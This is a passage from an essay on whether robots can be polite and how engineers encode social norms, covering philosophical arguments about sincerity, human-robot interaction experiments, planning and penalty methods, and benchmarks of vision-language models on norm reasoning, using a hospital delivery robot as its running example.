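Both kinds of politeness can also exist in one culture. Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed 17 native German speakers, most of them students, about politeness between people. Fourteen described adapting to the other person, such as by being indirect or telling a white lie, which fits Brown and Levinson's theory. Seven described learned rules, such as saying thank you or using the formal *Sie*, which is closer to Ide's discernment. The researchers concluded that the two theories may complement each other. The difference matters for engineers because a robot must judge moods and relationships to adapt to a listener, while it can apply a rule about *Sie* if it knows roughly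 whom it is talking to.

### The argument from sincerity

Partway through each interview, Lumer and Buschmeier revealed a Furhat, a talking robot head with a projected face, and asked how polite it would be. Sixteen of the 17 people said others, such as programmers or companies, controlled its behaviour, and 13 said it had no feelings. One said the robot was not polite, though perhaps the people who programmed it were.

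The remark suggests an argument that a robot cannot be polite at all:

1. To be polite to someone is to express respect for them.
2. Only something that has an attitude can express it.
3. A robot does not respect anybody.
4. So a robot cannot be polite.

The third step is safe to accept for a delivery robot, whatever one thinks about future machines. The second step is weaker, because a polite act does not always reveal a matching attitude. A hospital receptionist may despise a patient and still be perfectly polite. A defender could answer that the receptionist, unlike the robot, is at least capable of respect and knows what it would be to feel it. But the receptionist did not use that capacity here, and it is unclear why having it should make the act polite.

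The word "express" is also ambiguous. A letter of condolence expresses sympathy even if the secretary who drafted it felt none, and people call a letter polite without thinking that the letter itself respects them.

In *Appearing Respectful* (1999), the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that good manners are a way of directly acknowledging that other people deserve respect. On her view, a rude person fails to treat others with respect even if the rudeness does them no other harm, so appearances matter morally in their own right. Cheshire Calhoun argued in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that civility consists in communicating respect, tolerance and considerateness. People need shared conventions to communicate these attitudes, so someone can have great respect for others and still be uncivil by failing to show it.

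The robot can use the conventions that Calhoun had in mind, and if it uses the wrong ones it will seem rude even if its designers were considerate. But acknowledgement has to come from someone. If the robot pushes past patients without a word, then on Buss's view the hospital has treated them disrespectfully, much as it would by sending them insulting letters. If the robot says "excuse me", any respect this conveys comes from the hospital or the designers. The interviewee who credited the programmers reached much the same conclusion.

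In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Immanuel Kant described civilised people as actors who put on a show of affection and respect. He thought this deceived nobody, because everyone understands that it is not heartfelt. If he was right, politeness requires only the show of respect, so the argument's first premise is false and the robot's "excuse me" is no more dishonest than the receptionist's.

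Kant's defence of politeness works only where everyone understands that it is a pretence. A small child or a patient with dementia may believe that the robot cares about them, and so be deceived. Kant also thought that people who act out a virtue for long enough gradually acquire it. A delivery robot has no character to improve, so only the people who are polite in return could benefit in this way.

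The sincerity argument therefore shows only that the robot lacks the attitude that makes a person considerate. Its words can still be polite in the way a letter can be. The argument also does not settle whether the robot could follow a norm of politeness. On Bicchieri's account, a receptionist who says "excuse me" only because colleagues say it and expect it is following the norm, whether or not the receptionist respects the patient. A lack of respect would not, then, prevent the robot from following the norm, though something else might.

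### Do people prefer polite robots?

The first experiments on this subject tested people's politeness towards machines. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people gave a computer kinder reviews when that same computer asked for them. Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022) recount in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* that Nass and Byron Reeves inferred that people would expect computers to be polite in return. Later studies with humanoid robots had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues describe a receptionist robot that people liked better when it gave directions politely, though its politeness didn't improve their performance. They also describe a rude exercise coach that people disliked but exercised better with.

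Kumar's team wanted to test robots that do not look human, and doubted that Brown and Levinson's theory would suit them. Like Bar-Or and colleagues, they considered face too emotional a concept for interactions with machines, too dependent on speech and too variable across cultures. They added that many robots have no face, but this misunderstands the theory, which uses "face" to mean self-image. The surgeon has a self-image whether or not the robot has a physical face. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) defend applying the concept of face to social robots.

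The team instead used three rules that the linguist Robin Lakoff proposed in 1973: don't impose, give options, and be friendly. In eight experiments, 203 people either used a robot that set a table or watched it on video. The robot was an industrial arm for 97 of them and a small wheeled robot with a tray for the other 106. Everyone saw one version that ignored Lakoff's rules, one that only avoided imposing, and one that followed all three. The arm's most polite version introduced itself, asked when to start and which kind of meal to set for, and finished with "Bon appetite".

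The politest version received the highest ratings for enjoyment, satisfaction and trust, though its lead over the middle version on trust was too small to be reliable. Among young adults, 76.4% preferred it, compared with 48.8% of older adults. Another 27.4% of the older adults preferred the version with no politeness rules. The comparison of the most and least polite versions on satisfaction has a z-value of 127, which is far too large for a sample of this size and suggests a problem with the statistical model.

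The study's design also varied politeness and usefulness together. The arm's least polite version laid out dairy plates without asking, while the most polite version let people choose between dairy and meat, a choice that matters in a kosher home. People may have liked getting the right plates more than they liked being asked nicely. This problem is hard to avoid when testing Lakoff's second rule, because a robot that gives options is usually more useful as well as more polite. The results are good evidence that people like robots that consult them, but weaker evidence about courteous wording.

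### How should a robot refuse?

Mott, Fanganello and Williams varied the wording more directly. They recruited 31 people from a university community, with an average age of 23.5, to act out a scene in which two teammates and a robot build a circuit. Each participant played Riley, who made improper requests to the robot, a Furhat, after teammate Sam had left the room. Riley asked it to hand over Sam's pay code, improve the team's recorded time, agree that Sam was incompetent, or play a harmless prank on Sam.

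The robot had four replies, one for each of Brown and Levinson's spoken strategies. The blunt one called the request "absolutely wrong". The positively polite one opened with "Hey friend" and asked whether Riley was trying to get them into trouble. The negatively polite one apologised and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things". The hint was "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." Every participant heard all 16 combinations of request and reply.

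Mott, Smith and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *We Don't Ask Such Things*, in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2026. They recruited 200 people online, with an average age of 39.4, and showed each four videos of about ten seconds. The table gives average ratings from both studies on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Reply | Effective: laboratory | Effective: online | Appropriate: laboratory | Appropriate: online |
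|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Positive politeness | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Negative politeness | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Hint | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

Participants in both studies thought the two direct replies would work better and found the formal apology the most appropriate. One online participant complained that the robot's vaguer answers weren't even a yes or no. The researchers recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that a robot should match the harshness of its reply to the seriousness of the request but use only direct language. Such a robot would be blunt about the pay code and formal about the prank.

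The ratings support directness more than matching the reply's harshness to the request. The researchers had predicted that harsher replies would seem more proportionate to worse requests, but neither study found this. Online, the formal reply was about as effective as the blunt one and more appropriate, with no clear sign that this depended on the request. A robot that always gave the formal reply would have done about as well on both measures as one that varied its reply. The formal reply's main drawback was that people tended to find it more polite than the request deserved.

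It is also uncertain whether these preferences are specific to robots, because neither experiment included a human speaker. "Hey friend", followed by a sarcastic question, might irritate people just as much from a colleague. Participants in the laboratory rated the formal reply as more polite than the hint, although Brown and Levinson ranked hints as more cautious. But Shoshana Blum-Kulka had already found in 1987 that people considered conventional requests such as "Could you...?" more polite than hints when the speaker was human. The online participants did not find the indirect replies noticeably less natural. Average naturalness ratings ranged only from 4.58 to 4.91, and just five of the 200 participants commented on the robot's choice of language when invited to write freely.

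The success of the formal reply bears on Kant's remark. The reply began with "I am sorry", although a Furhat does not feel sorry. People apparently accepted this as a formula, as they accept "yours sincerely" from a stranger. "Hey friend" implies a relationship, and Mott and colleagues suggest that such familiarity may seem disingenuous from a robot. For the corridor, this favours "Excuse me, could I get past?" over a joke, though both experiments tested refusals, not requests.

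### When a polite robot makes mistakes

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested whether politeness softens people's annoyance at a robot's mistakes. Of the 59 engineering students in Israel who took part, 30 used a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, and 29 used a mobile robot that visited rooms in a maze to find the letters of a word. Each student tried four versions of one robot, which was either polite or strict and either correct or mistaken. The polite versions followed all of Lakoff's rules, and the strict ones gave instructions and offered no choices.

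The students rated the polite and correct robot highest. With both robots, they also rated the strict but correct version above the polite one that made mistakes. When the strict arm made mistakes, it brought cubes in an awkward order, whereas the polite arm invited the student to pick a colour and then fetched a different one. Offering people a choice and then ignoring it is impolite by Lakoff's second rule. The polite but mistaken robot may therefore have been polite only in its wording, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of bad manners from those of bad performance.

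Some evidence suggests that a robot can regain some trust after a mistake. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of tasks like those on a construction site, a robot's expressive reactions to its own errors repaired some of the lost trust, mostly in delivery tasks, but did not make up for poor performance. Optimistic participants accepted a single error and were largely indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct it. People became less willing to give the robot further work after as few as two errors. A hospital robot that takes the wrong medicines to a ward should therefore presumably give fetching the right ones priority over apologising.

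Other mistakes break social norms directly. In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* (2023), Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues had a robot cheat and make loud noises during a scavenger hunt, and found that participants' trust, enjoyment and comfort fell. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (*Science Robotics*, July 2026), is the most detailed study of such behaviour.

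In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. With half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh", while with the others it said the same things but stayed still. Each man had three sessions that combined small talk with two joint tasks. In the first task, he chose an item to have on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the second, he ranked five paintings and could revise his ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the men to repeat themselves.

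After the errors, Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and their trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. The groups differed mainly in how the measurements were related. With the expressive Pepper, errors increased activity in two areas at the front of the brain that people use to reason about other minds. Men who trusted the robot less had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, and the robot influenced them less. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless Pepper. They concluded that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social offences and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

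The fall in influence is less surprising than it sounds, because people have good reason to ignore an illogical argument, however polite the speaker is. The errors combined rudeness with incompetence, so the study doesn't show how much damage the interruptions did by themselves. Errors always came last in the main design, when the men may have been tired of the robot, although Topoglu and colleagues report small effects in the same direction when they varied the order. The analysis linking brain activity to behaviour was exploratory. Activity in those brain areas is also indirect evidence of what the men were thinking, since those areas have other functions.

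In an article reprinted in IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers acknowledge further limits: all the participants were young men, they met only one design of robot, and the sensor reached only the front of the brain. A plain delivery robot is more like the motionless Pepper than the expressive one. If the result holds more widely, adding a smiling face and a chatty voice could make people more engaged with the robot but also more offended when it blocks a doorway.

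### The person behind Pepper

A hidden operator controlled Pepper's words and interruptions from a script, without the men's knowledge. The operator may have respected the men while making Pepper interrupt them, or been bored while making it nod along, but these attitudes would not have changed what the men saw and heard, and so would not have affected their reactions. The men would have reacted the same way if software had replaced the operator and produced the same performance.

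The experiments cannot settle whether a robot is polite, because they measure how people respond to a display of respect, while the sincerity argument is about whether there is any respect behind it. Someone who agrees with Kant that the display is enough can use the ratings as evidence that a robot's politeness succeeded, but someone who thinks politeness needs a respectful agent can accept every rating, however large the sample, and still deny that the robot was polite.

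Ratings of a robot can also change when its words stay the same. Kaptelinin and colleagues showed 24 people a scene in which a robot waiter and a customer were each either polite or rude. A rude robot seemed fairer to them if the customer had been rude to it, even though the rudeness gave the robot no grievance.

Questionnaires can hide this disagreement. Mott and colleagues asked how polite or harsh each reply was, a question people can answer without judging the robot itself. In Lumer and Buschmeier's interviews, where people could use their own words, many expected the robot to say the right phrases, and nearly all of them attributed its manners to its makers.

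## Ways of writing social norms into a robot

Engineers can write social norms as explicit rules and add them to the robot's plan, or attach a penalty to rude behaviour. They can also collect norms by asking people what is proper, or use a language model for part of the judgement. Many systems combine these methods, but this section takes them separately to make it easier to see how each one works and where it fails.

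### Rules added to a plan

*Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots* (Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues, 2015) describes a mobile robot with no arms that had to fetch paper from a printer and deliver it behind a closed door, so it needed help twice. A planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal, produced five steps: go to the printer, have someone load the paper, go to the door, have someone open it, and drive through. The plan did not include greeting or thanking anyone.

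The team kept its social norms in a separate list. Each norm is a pair (φ, a), meaning the robot must perform action a whenever condition φ holds. One norm requires the robot to say thank you when it has received help, and another requires it to approach someone when it needs help and nobody is close. A further list links these general conditions to the task, for example by specifying that the robot needs help just before someone loads the paper.

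A program then takes the plan one step at a time, works out which conditions hold before, during and after the step, and inserts the actions that the norms require. Inserted actions can trigger more norms. For example, the robot must approach someone because it needs help with the paper, and once it is close to them, it must also greet them, say please and explain why it is asking. The executable version of the plan grew from 12 actions to 34.

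A programmer could write the longer plan by hand, but would have to rewrite it for every new task. With this method, engineers can switch a norm on or off and regenerate the plan. The team tried different sets of norms in 70 runs over three days, approaching people in their department's corridor without warning. The robot finished its task with human help in 42% of the runs, and in another 42% nobody answered its request. These figures do not show whether the norms helped, which the team did not intend to measure with them.

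The method fails when a situation arises that nobody listed, or when a rule's wording fits a situation but its purpose does not. Under one of the team's norms, the robot stops when its surroundings are crowded and moves on only when the crowd has gone. That may be considerate in a university department, but in a hospital corridor that is crowded all morning, it would delay deliveries of medicine until the afternoon.

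Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, go further in separating a norm from the place where it applies. They write norms about roles, and call a bundle of roles, actions, objects and norms an institution. In football, a goalkeeper must defend the goal. Children in a meadow and robots in a competition can both use that norm, provided that somebody settles who is in goal and which two trees are the goalposts. Tomic and colleagues call this assignment a grounding. In their notation, the corridor norm might be

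mustNot((passer, interrupts, talker)).

On one ward, the grounding would specify that the delivery robot is the passer, two nurses by the window are the talkers, and driving between them is interrupting. Another ward would use the same norm with a different grounding.

This makes the norm portable, but the difficult judgement of who counts as a talker now has to be made in the grounding. Each agent in the framework also has only one role, so a nurse who chats to a colleague while they both walk along the corridor would have to be either a passer or a talker.

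### Penalties and bans

Engineers can specify how bad each kind of breach is instead of prescribing the robot's actions. Carlucci's team describe an earlier program of this type, the Human Aware Task Planner, in which social rules define penalties for unwelcome situations. The planner adds up the penalties for each possible plan and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the ward by a 10-metre path between two people talking, or by a 14-metre path around them. Each path scores 1 point per metre, plus a penalty of p points if it passes between the two people, and the robot takes the path with the lower score. The direct path scores 10 + p and the detour scores 14, so the robot goes around if p is more than 4. The penalty p is the greatest extra distance, in metres, that the designers will accept to avoid disturbing a conversation.

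The robot's software may have only an estimate of the probability q that the two people are talking. If p is 6 and the software multiplies it by q, the total for the direct path is 10 + 6q. This exceeds 14 only if q is more than two thirds, so the robot would still drive between the two people if q were 60%.

Now suppose that somebody has parked a bed across the detour.

| Robot | Both paths open | Detour blocked |
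|---|---|---|
| No rule about conversations | Goes between them (10 against 14) | Goes between them |
| Penalty of 3 | Goes between them (13 against 14) | Goes between them |
| Penalty of 6 | Goes round (14 against 16) | Goes between them, at a cost of 16 |
| Absolute ban | Goes round | Stops |

When both paths are open, the robot with a penalty of 6 and the robot with the ban behave the same way. When the bed is in the way, the robot with the penalty breaks the norm, while the one with the ban stays where it is. The ban is an example of regimentation, which means building a system so that it cannot violate a given norm. A penalty discourages the violation but leaves it possible.

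The table assumes that the penalised robot cannot wait and that failing to deliver the medicines would be worse than interrupting. If each second of waiting costs 0.1, then waiting t seconds for the bed to move and taking the detour costs 14 + 0.1t. This is less than 16 if t is under 20, so a robot that expects a porter to move the bed within that time should wait. If failing to deliver costs 500, a penalty above 490 would make the robot stop for good, just as the ban does. If the drug were urgent and failing to deliver it cost 5,000, the penalised robot would go through, but the robot with the ban would still stop.

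Software designers have used both approaches. Tomic and colleagues describe several frameworks for organising groups of software agents, such as ISLANDER, in which agents cannot violate norms. They also report general agreement that, in open systems with many kinds of agents, an agent might break a norm if it would be better off doing so and accepting the consequences.

A ban suits the speed limit because the robot can nearly always comply by slowing down. It suits the corridor rule less well, because people make exceptions to that rule all the time and a robot that stops in a narrow passage gets in the way. If the designers had also banned blocking the corridor, the robot would have no permitted action left.

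A ban also depends on what the robot can detect. If its camera misses one of the two people, the robot will drive between them and its software will not register a violation. Regimentation rules out violations only in the robot's model of the corridor, which can be wrong.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) compares a penalty with something close to a ban in a simulated supermarket. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The shopper in the simulation lost 1 point for each step, gained 1,000 for reaching the shopping baskets and lost 50 for every norm violation, such as bumping into a wall or coming too close to another shopper. After 2,500 practice runs it reached the baskets every time, but Scheutz and Little report that such learners violate norms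 during training and even afterwards.

The violations more likely came from imperfect learning than from too small a penalty. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, 50 points would offset a detour of 50 steps, and the shop measures only 19 squares by 23. A trial-and-error learner has to commit some violations to find out that they are penalized, whereas a planner with a map can calculate the penalty in advance.

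Their alternative was a learner that began by watching demonstrations. If it always saw the same action in a given position, it treated that action as obligatory. If it saw several, it treated them all as permitted. It treated any action it had not seen as forbidden. This left one obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. The learner violated no norms and could complete the task almost every time from the start of training.

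The learner's record depends on good demonstrations and on every action succeeding. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that if a failed action left the learner in a position where no shopper had stood in the demonstrations, it would have no learned way to get out. The delivery robot would have the same problem if a visitor pushed it into an alcove.

### Norms from people's judgments

The penalty of 6 in the corridor example was invented. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose to get such values from the community in which the robot will work. They write a norm as

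N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩,

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the strength of the demand, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription, and P is how widely people comply.

To find out which norms people associate with a place, the team showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library and a restaurant. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. On average, 77% of them thought of the most common prescription for a scene, but fewer than a fifth thought of the tenth most common. In another study, 100 people judged ready-made lists. More than nine in ten accepted the prescriptions that the first group had written for the scene, so open questions miss norms that people hold. But about half also accepted prescriptions written for other scenes, so lists may pick up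 norms that people don't hold.

People produced fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. They were also worse at telling which prohibitions belonged to which scene. This could affect the corridor rule, which an interviewer can phrase as a prescription ("go round people who are talking") or as a prohibition ("don't walk between them"). The team suggests adding other sources. For a robot that assists nurses, it would consult training materials and hospital manuals, and interview the people concerned.

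The robot then tries to reach its goal while violating the norms as little as possible. Malle and colleagues treat efficiency as one more norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3. If the staff give the corridor rule a force of 0.6, the robot goes round rather than cutting through, because taking the less efficient route violates the weaker norm. The robot gets no reward for obeying norms, since it could then collect endless rewards for things like not crashing into walls.

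As it stands, this sum would give the same answer for a detour of 4 metres and one of 400. With a penalty of 6 instead, the robot would cut through the conversation if going round it added more than 6 metres to its journey. Anyone using graded norms still has to specify how the demand for efficiency grows with the delay.

Malle and colleagues want people to teach the robot this kind of balance in a "Norm Learning Game". A teacher might tell a simulated robot that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes what to do, and the teacher can correct its idea of where it is, add a norm that it has missed or change the strength of one. For instance, a robot that has learned to be quiet in patients' rooms may now have to learn to announce itself when it brings medication. Because the robot is simulated, its mistakes hurt nobody, and people can correct breaches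 that it would rarely see on a ward where people follow the norms. The team had built parts of this method but had not yet tested it as a whole.

### Rules with a language model attached

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) wrote the norms for their SONAR system themselves. The system also uses a language model, Microsoft's DialoGPT, trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, but only to help produce the robot's side of the conversation.

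Some of SONAR's rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of 2 metres might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and as "medium" to degree 0.2. One rule treats a low distance as a sign that the situation is personal, and another makes the robot speak quietly in personal situations. The software combines the partly true rules to choose a volume. Other rules are plain obligations and prohibitions. The robot must greet any visible person at a social distance whom it has not yet greeted, and it may not raise another topic first.

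In December 2022, 25 people at Delft University of Technology talked to a small humanoid robot, a Nao, running this software. The participants greeted it, put on a captain's hat, told it a secret, looked at an object and said goodbye. The robot was supposed to respond suitably each time, for example by saluting the person in the hat as its superior and saying "Sir".

The robot did what it was supposed to do in 77% of cases on average. Its accuracy, which also counts responses at the wrong moment as errors, was 63%. It greeted 24 of the 25 people correctly. It also deferred to every captain, but 11 times it did so at the wrong moment, because the rule only checked whether a captain's hat was in view and the hat was lying on the table. It did worst at noticing what a person was looking at, with a success rate of 52% and an accuracy of 26%.

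Participants also talked to a version of the robot without the social rules and found the SONAR version more sociable and considerate. The rules made the SONAR robot start conversations and ask questions as well as behave politely, so some of the difference may be due to its taking the initiative.

SONAR can adjust its fuzzy terms to a particular society, though Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this only in simulation. When the robot observes how far apart people stand in social situations, it shifts its setting for a "medium" distance towards the average. It learns what people do this way, but not what they think they should do, and Bicchieri's definition covers both. If the staff keep further apart during a flu outbreak, the robot will adopt the wider gap whether or not anyone thinks it proper.

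Newer models can do more of the interpreting. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words, so the delivery robot could in principle send it a picture of the corridor and ask whether to drive between the two people. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five such models on cases in which people kept or broke five norms. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% correct on written cases and 92.5% on cases shown in pictures. The models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about other norms, such as a rule that people should rebuke rule-breakers.

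The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that most existing datasets test whether a model can interpret a scene with people in it, but a robot also has to turn that interpretation into a path. Even if a model correctly identifies an interruption as rude, another part of the software still has to set how long a detour the robot should take to avoid it, such as 4 metres or 40.

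### How well models judge what to do

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can choose a suitable action when norms conflict. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but wading straight in is unsafe, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first. For each question, a model has to pick the best of five next actions, pick the best justification, and mark every sensible action.

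The table gives the results as percentages. The last row measures how far a model's selection overlaps with the selection that people agreed on.

| Task | People | Best model | Giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose both the action and its justification | 92.4 | 53.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 25.3 |
| Choose the action | 92.4 | 60.2 (o4-mini) | 25.3 |
| Mark all the sensible actions | 85.1 | 66.0 (GPT-4o, from a written description) | 40.5 |

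These models date from early 2025 or before, and general-purpose models have advanced a long way since, so newer ones probably do better. The human score also needs careful reading, because two people checked each question and the researchers settled disagreements, so the test favours situations with an answer that people can agree on. The models also saw one frame per second, with the frames joined into a single image, which may have hidden some of what the people could see.

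Even so, the main problem seems to be reasoning rather than perception. When Rezaei's team reviewed the models' written reasoning on 100 questions, more than 70% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, such as giving priority to the wrong one. Less than a quarter came from misperceiving the scene. *VideoNorms* (2025), a test with clips from American and Chinese television shows, makes a similar distinction in its scoring. A model that notices a smile but not that it indicates sincerity gets only partial credit.

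GPT-4o, which was in both sets of tests, scored 92.5% on pictures of people keeping or breaking one of five norms but only 39.8% on EgoNormia's combined task. The tests differ in several ways, so the gap has more than one possible cause. But recognising that somebody has broken a familiar rule is probably easier than choosing what to do when two rules conflict, as the delivery robot must.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a more specific weakness. In a pilot with 543 EgoNormia questions, its researchers added an option describing something already happening in the video. One model chose this option 35.0% of the time and another 51.6%. When the added option came from an unrelated video, the models chose it only about 10% of the time. Accuracy was lower with the option from the same video than with the unrelated one: 42.4% compared with 57.5% for the first model, and 32.4% compared with 62.6% for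 the second.

The models seem to have confused what someone was doing with what they themselves should do next. If a nurse walks up to two colleagues in the corridor and stands between them to join their conversation, a robot with this weakness might follow her into the group.

Rezaei's team improved the results by letting a model look up similar examples before it answered. Performance rose by 10% on EgoNormia questions the team had held back and nearly doubled on videos of robots. A hospital could presumably do something similar with a file of cases from its own wards, though it would have to keep the file up to date.

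### Expectations in real time

The situation in a corridor can change while a robot is still working out what to do. Brinck, Balkenius and Johansson (2016), in *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that social norms regulate interaction in real time. On their view, people coordinate using changing information about their own and other people's attention, intentions and emotions. A robot should behave similarly to a person, which means adapting to what others expect at that moment.

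If one of the two nurses looks up, steps back and waves the robot through, the rule about going round no longer applies, because she has made it clear that she expects the robot to pass. A robot that calculated its route from two positions on a map would still make the detour.

SONAR's results support the view that timing matters. Across the five tasks, the robot did the right thing 145 times, but 49 of those actions, about a third, came at the wrong time. Its responses took 1.87 seconds on average, with large variations, and some participants had left the room before it said goodbye. At the speed limit of 1.2 metres per second, the delivery robot would cover more than 2 metres in 1.87 seconds, which could take it into the middle of the conversation.

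Vision-language models have had trouble with the same kind of information. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) tests them on scenes that a robot recorded in crowds. It numbers each pedestrian and adds a view from above to make the task easier. According to *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, the models still struggled to understand where people were, how they were moving and how they related to one another. In EgoNormia, models did poorly on questions about making one's intentions clear. Rezaei and colleagues add that models that reason at length tend to be too slow for a robot.

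But a robot can follow some norms with very little understanding of what people expect. The Nao had no theory of these expectations, yet it greeted 24 of 25 people correctly by checking whether a person was visible at a social distance and whether it had already greeted them. Even if Brinck and colleagues are right about how people follow norms, a robot could handle many short, standard encounters with simple rules.

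Giving a robot expectations is also not enough to make it behave well. In *Handling robot sociality*, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino programmed a simulated Nao to pursue social values, such as politeness, by following the norms that go with them. When the robot follows a norm, it expects a certain response within a certain time. Each time the response doesn't come in time, a counter goes down, and when it reaches zero the robot gives up the value and its norms.

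These differ from the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, and a failure to respond is weak evidence about whether others follow the norm or think one should. Nurses too busy to answer a robot's "good morning" may still want it to stay out of their conversations. The published procedure never raises the counter again, so a few busy shifts could make the robot permanently impolite.

### The letter and the spirit

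People also rely on a norm's unstated purposes and limits when circumstances change. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) calls these its "spirit". It is polite to return a greeting, but a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a busy hospital hallway to do so follows the norm without serving its purpose. The paper also describes a real delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked someone in a wheelchair by waiting on the kerb ramp at a crossing.

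Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot cannot learn the spirit of a norm from data alone. Something everyone does may be obligatory or just the best way to get what they want, and something nobody does may be forbidden or just pointless. A robot that cannot tell these apart will not know what to do in a new situation. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that feedback from people would solve the problem, since it is unclear how many examples would teach a machine what "show her some respect" requires. They recommend combining data with explicit reasoning that people can inspect and challenge.

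The supermarket simulation gives their argument some support. Scheutz and Little tried inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. After about 50 hours, the program had worked out that the shopper gained 1,000 points at the baskets and lost 1 for each step. The original rewards had also included the 50-point penalty for violating norms, but the recovered version that they describe has no such term. They judged it useless for learning norms. A shopper who keeps a polite distance on the way to the baskets can look just like one who happened to take the shortest route. (Scheutz is an author of both the argument and the experiment, and this was one simple task.)

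The pilot in *EgoGapBench* suggests the same conclusion, because the models' outputs tended to follow whatever people in the scene were doing. SONAR's method of copying average distances has the same limitation.

The argument is weaker against language models, which learn from text as well as behaviour. People write about why norms exist, complain about those who apply them too literally and argue over exceptions, so the training data contains some of the spirit of the norms. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 15.0% on EgoNormia's combined task when given only the questions, and 41.5% when also given a written description of the scene. Rezaei and colleagues take such gains as a sign that reasoning about norms improves with reasoning in general. If they are right, the low scores of early 2025 are not evidence of a permanent limit.

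Explicit rules can also miss the purpose of a norm. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote the rule about the captain's hat by hand, and it made the robot defer to a hat on a table. The supermarket learner had explicit obligations, but it could not have worked out what to do if it had strayed one square from where it had seen others walk. Writing a rule down makes it easier to find out why a robot went wrong, but the rule can still be a bad one.

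It is also hard to test whether a model understands the spirit of a norm. In EgoNormia, models pick a justification, but a model can pick the right one without having used it to choose the action. *NoRA* (2026) goes further by requiring a model to work out the relevant facts from a first-person video and connect them to reasons and possible next actions. To get full credit for advising the robot to go round, a model would have to cite the two nurses' conversation, not just the width of the corridor.

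A combined design for the delivery robot could store the corridor rule together with its purpose, which is to avoid interrupting people. A vision-language model would judge whether there was anyone to interrupt. It could let the robot pass between two strangers waiting for a lift, but send it round two nurses discussing a chart side by side. A rule about people facing each other would miss the nurses. The planner would turn the model's judgement into a penalty, while the motor controller would ban the robot from exceeding the speed limit, and the model could not change this limit. If the model failed to recognise that the nurses were talking, the robot would interrupt them but still keep to the speed limit.

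## Whether conduct fixed by design can follow a norm

A delivery robot that combined all these methods would still do only what its design led it to do. A sceptic can argue from this that the robot never follows the corridor norm, however considerately it moves:

1. To follow a norm, an agent must be able to break it.
2. To follow a norm, an agent must also act because of the norm.
3. A robot whose design fixes its conduct cannot break a norm and does not act because of one.
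4. So such a robot does not follow norms. It only conforms to them.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to language models, similarly argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule means belonging to a practice in which other people can assess, correct and justify what one does.

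The sceptic's argument has two halves, and either one, if true, is enough to show that the robot does not follow norms. The first is that following a norm requires the ability to break it, which the robot lacks, and the second is that it requires acting because of the norm, which the robot never does. An opponent therefore has to answer both. Showing that the robot can break every rule in the hospital, for example, would not show that it ever acts because of one.

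### Whether a norm must be breakable

Von Wright's remark that people can break customs, while nature cannot break its laws, gives the sceptic some support. An astronomer has to correct a law that the planets depart from, whereas the authorities usually try to correct people who disobey a law of the state. In his Gifford Lectures, von Wright added that exceptions alone do not explain the difference, since statistical laws of nature also allow them.

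However, his remark is about rules, while the sceptic's claim is about each agent that follows one. A rule that nobody could ever break would not be a custom, but that does not mean everyone who keeps a custom must be able to break it on every occasion.

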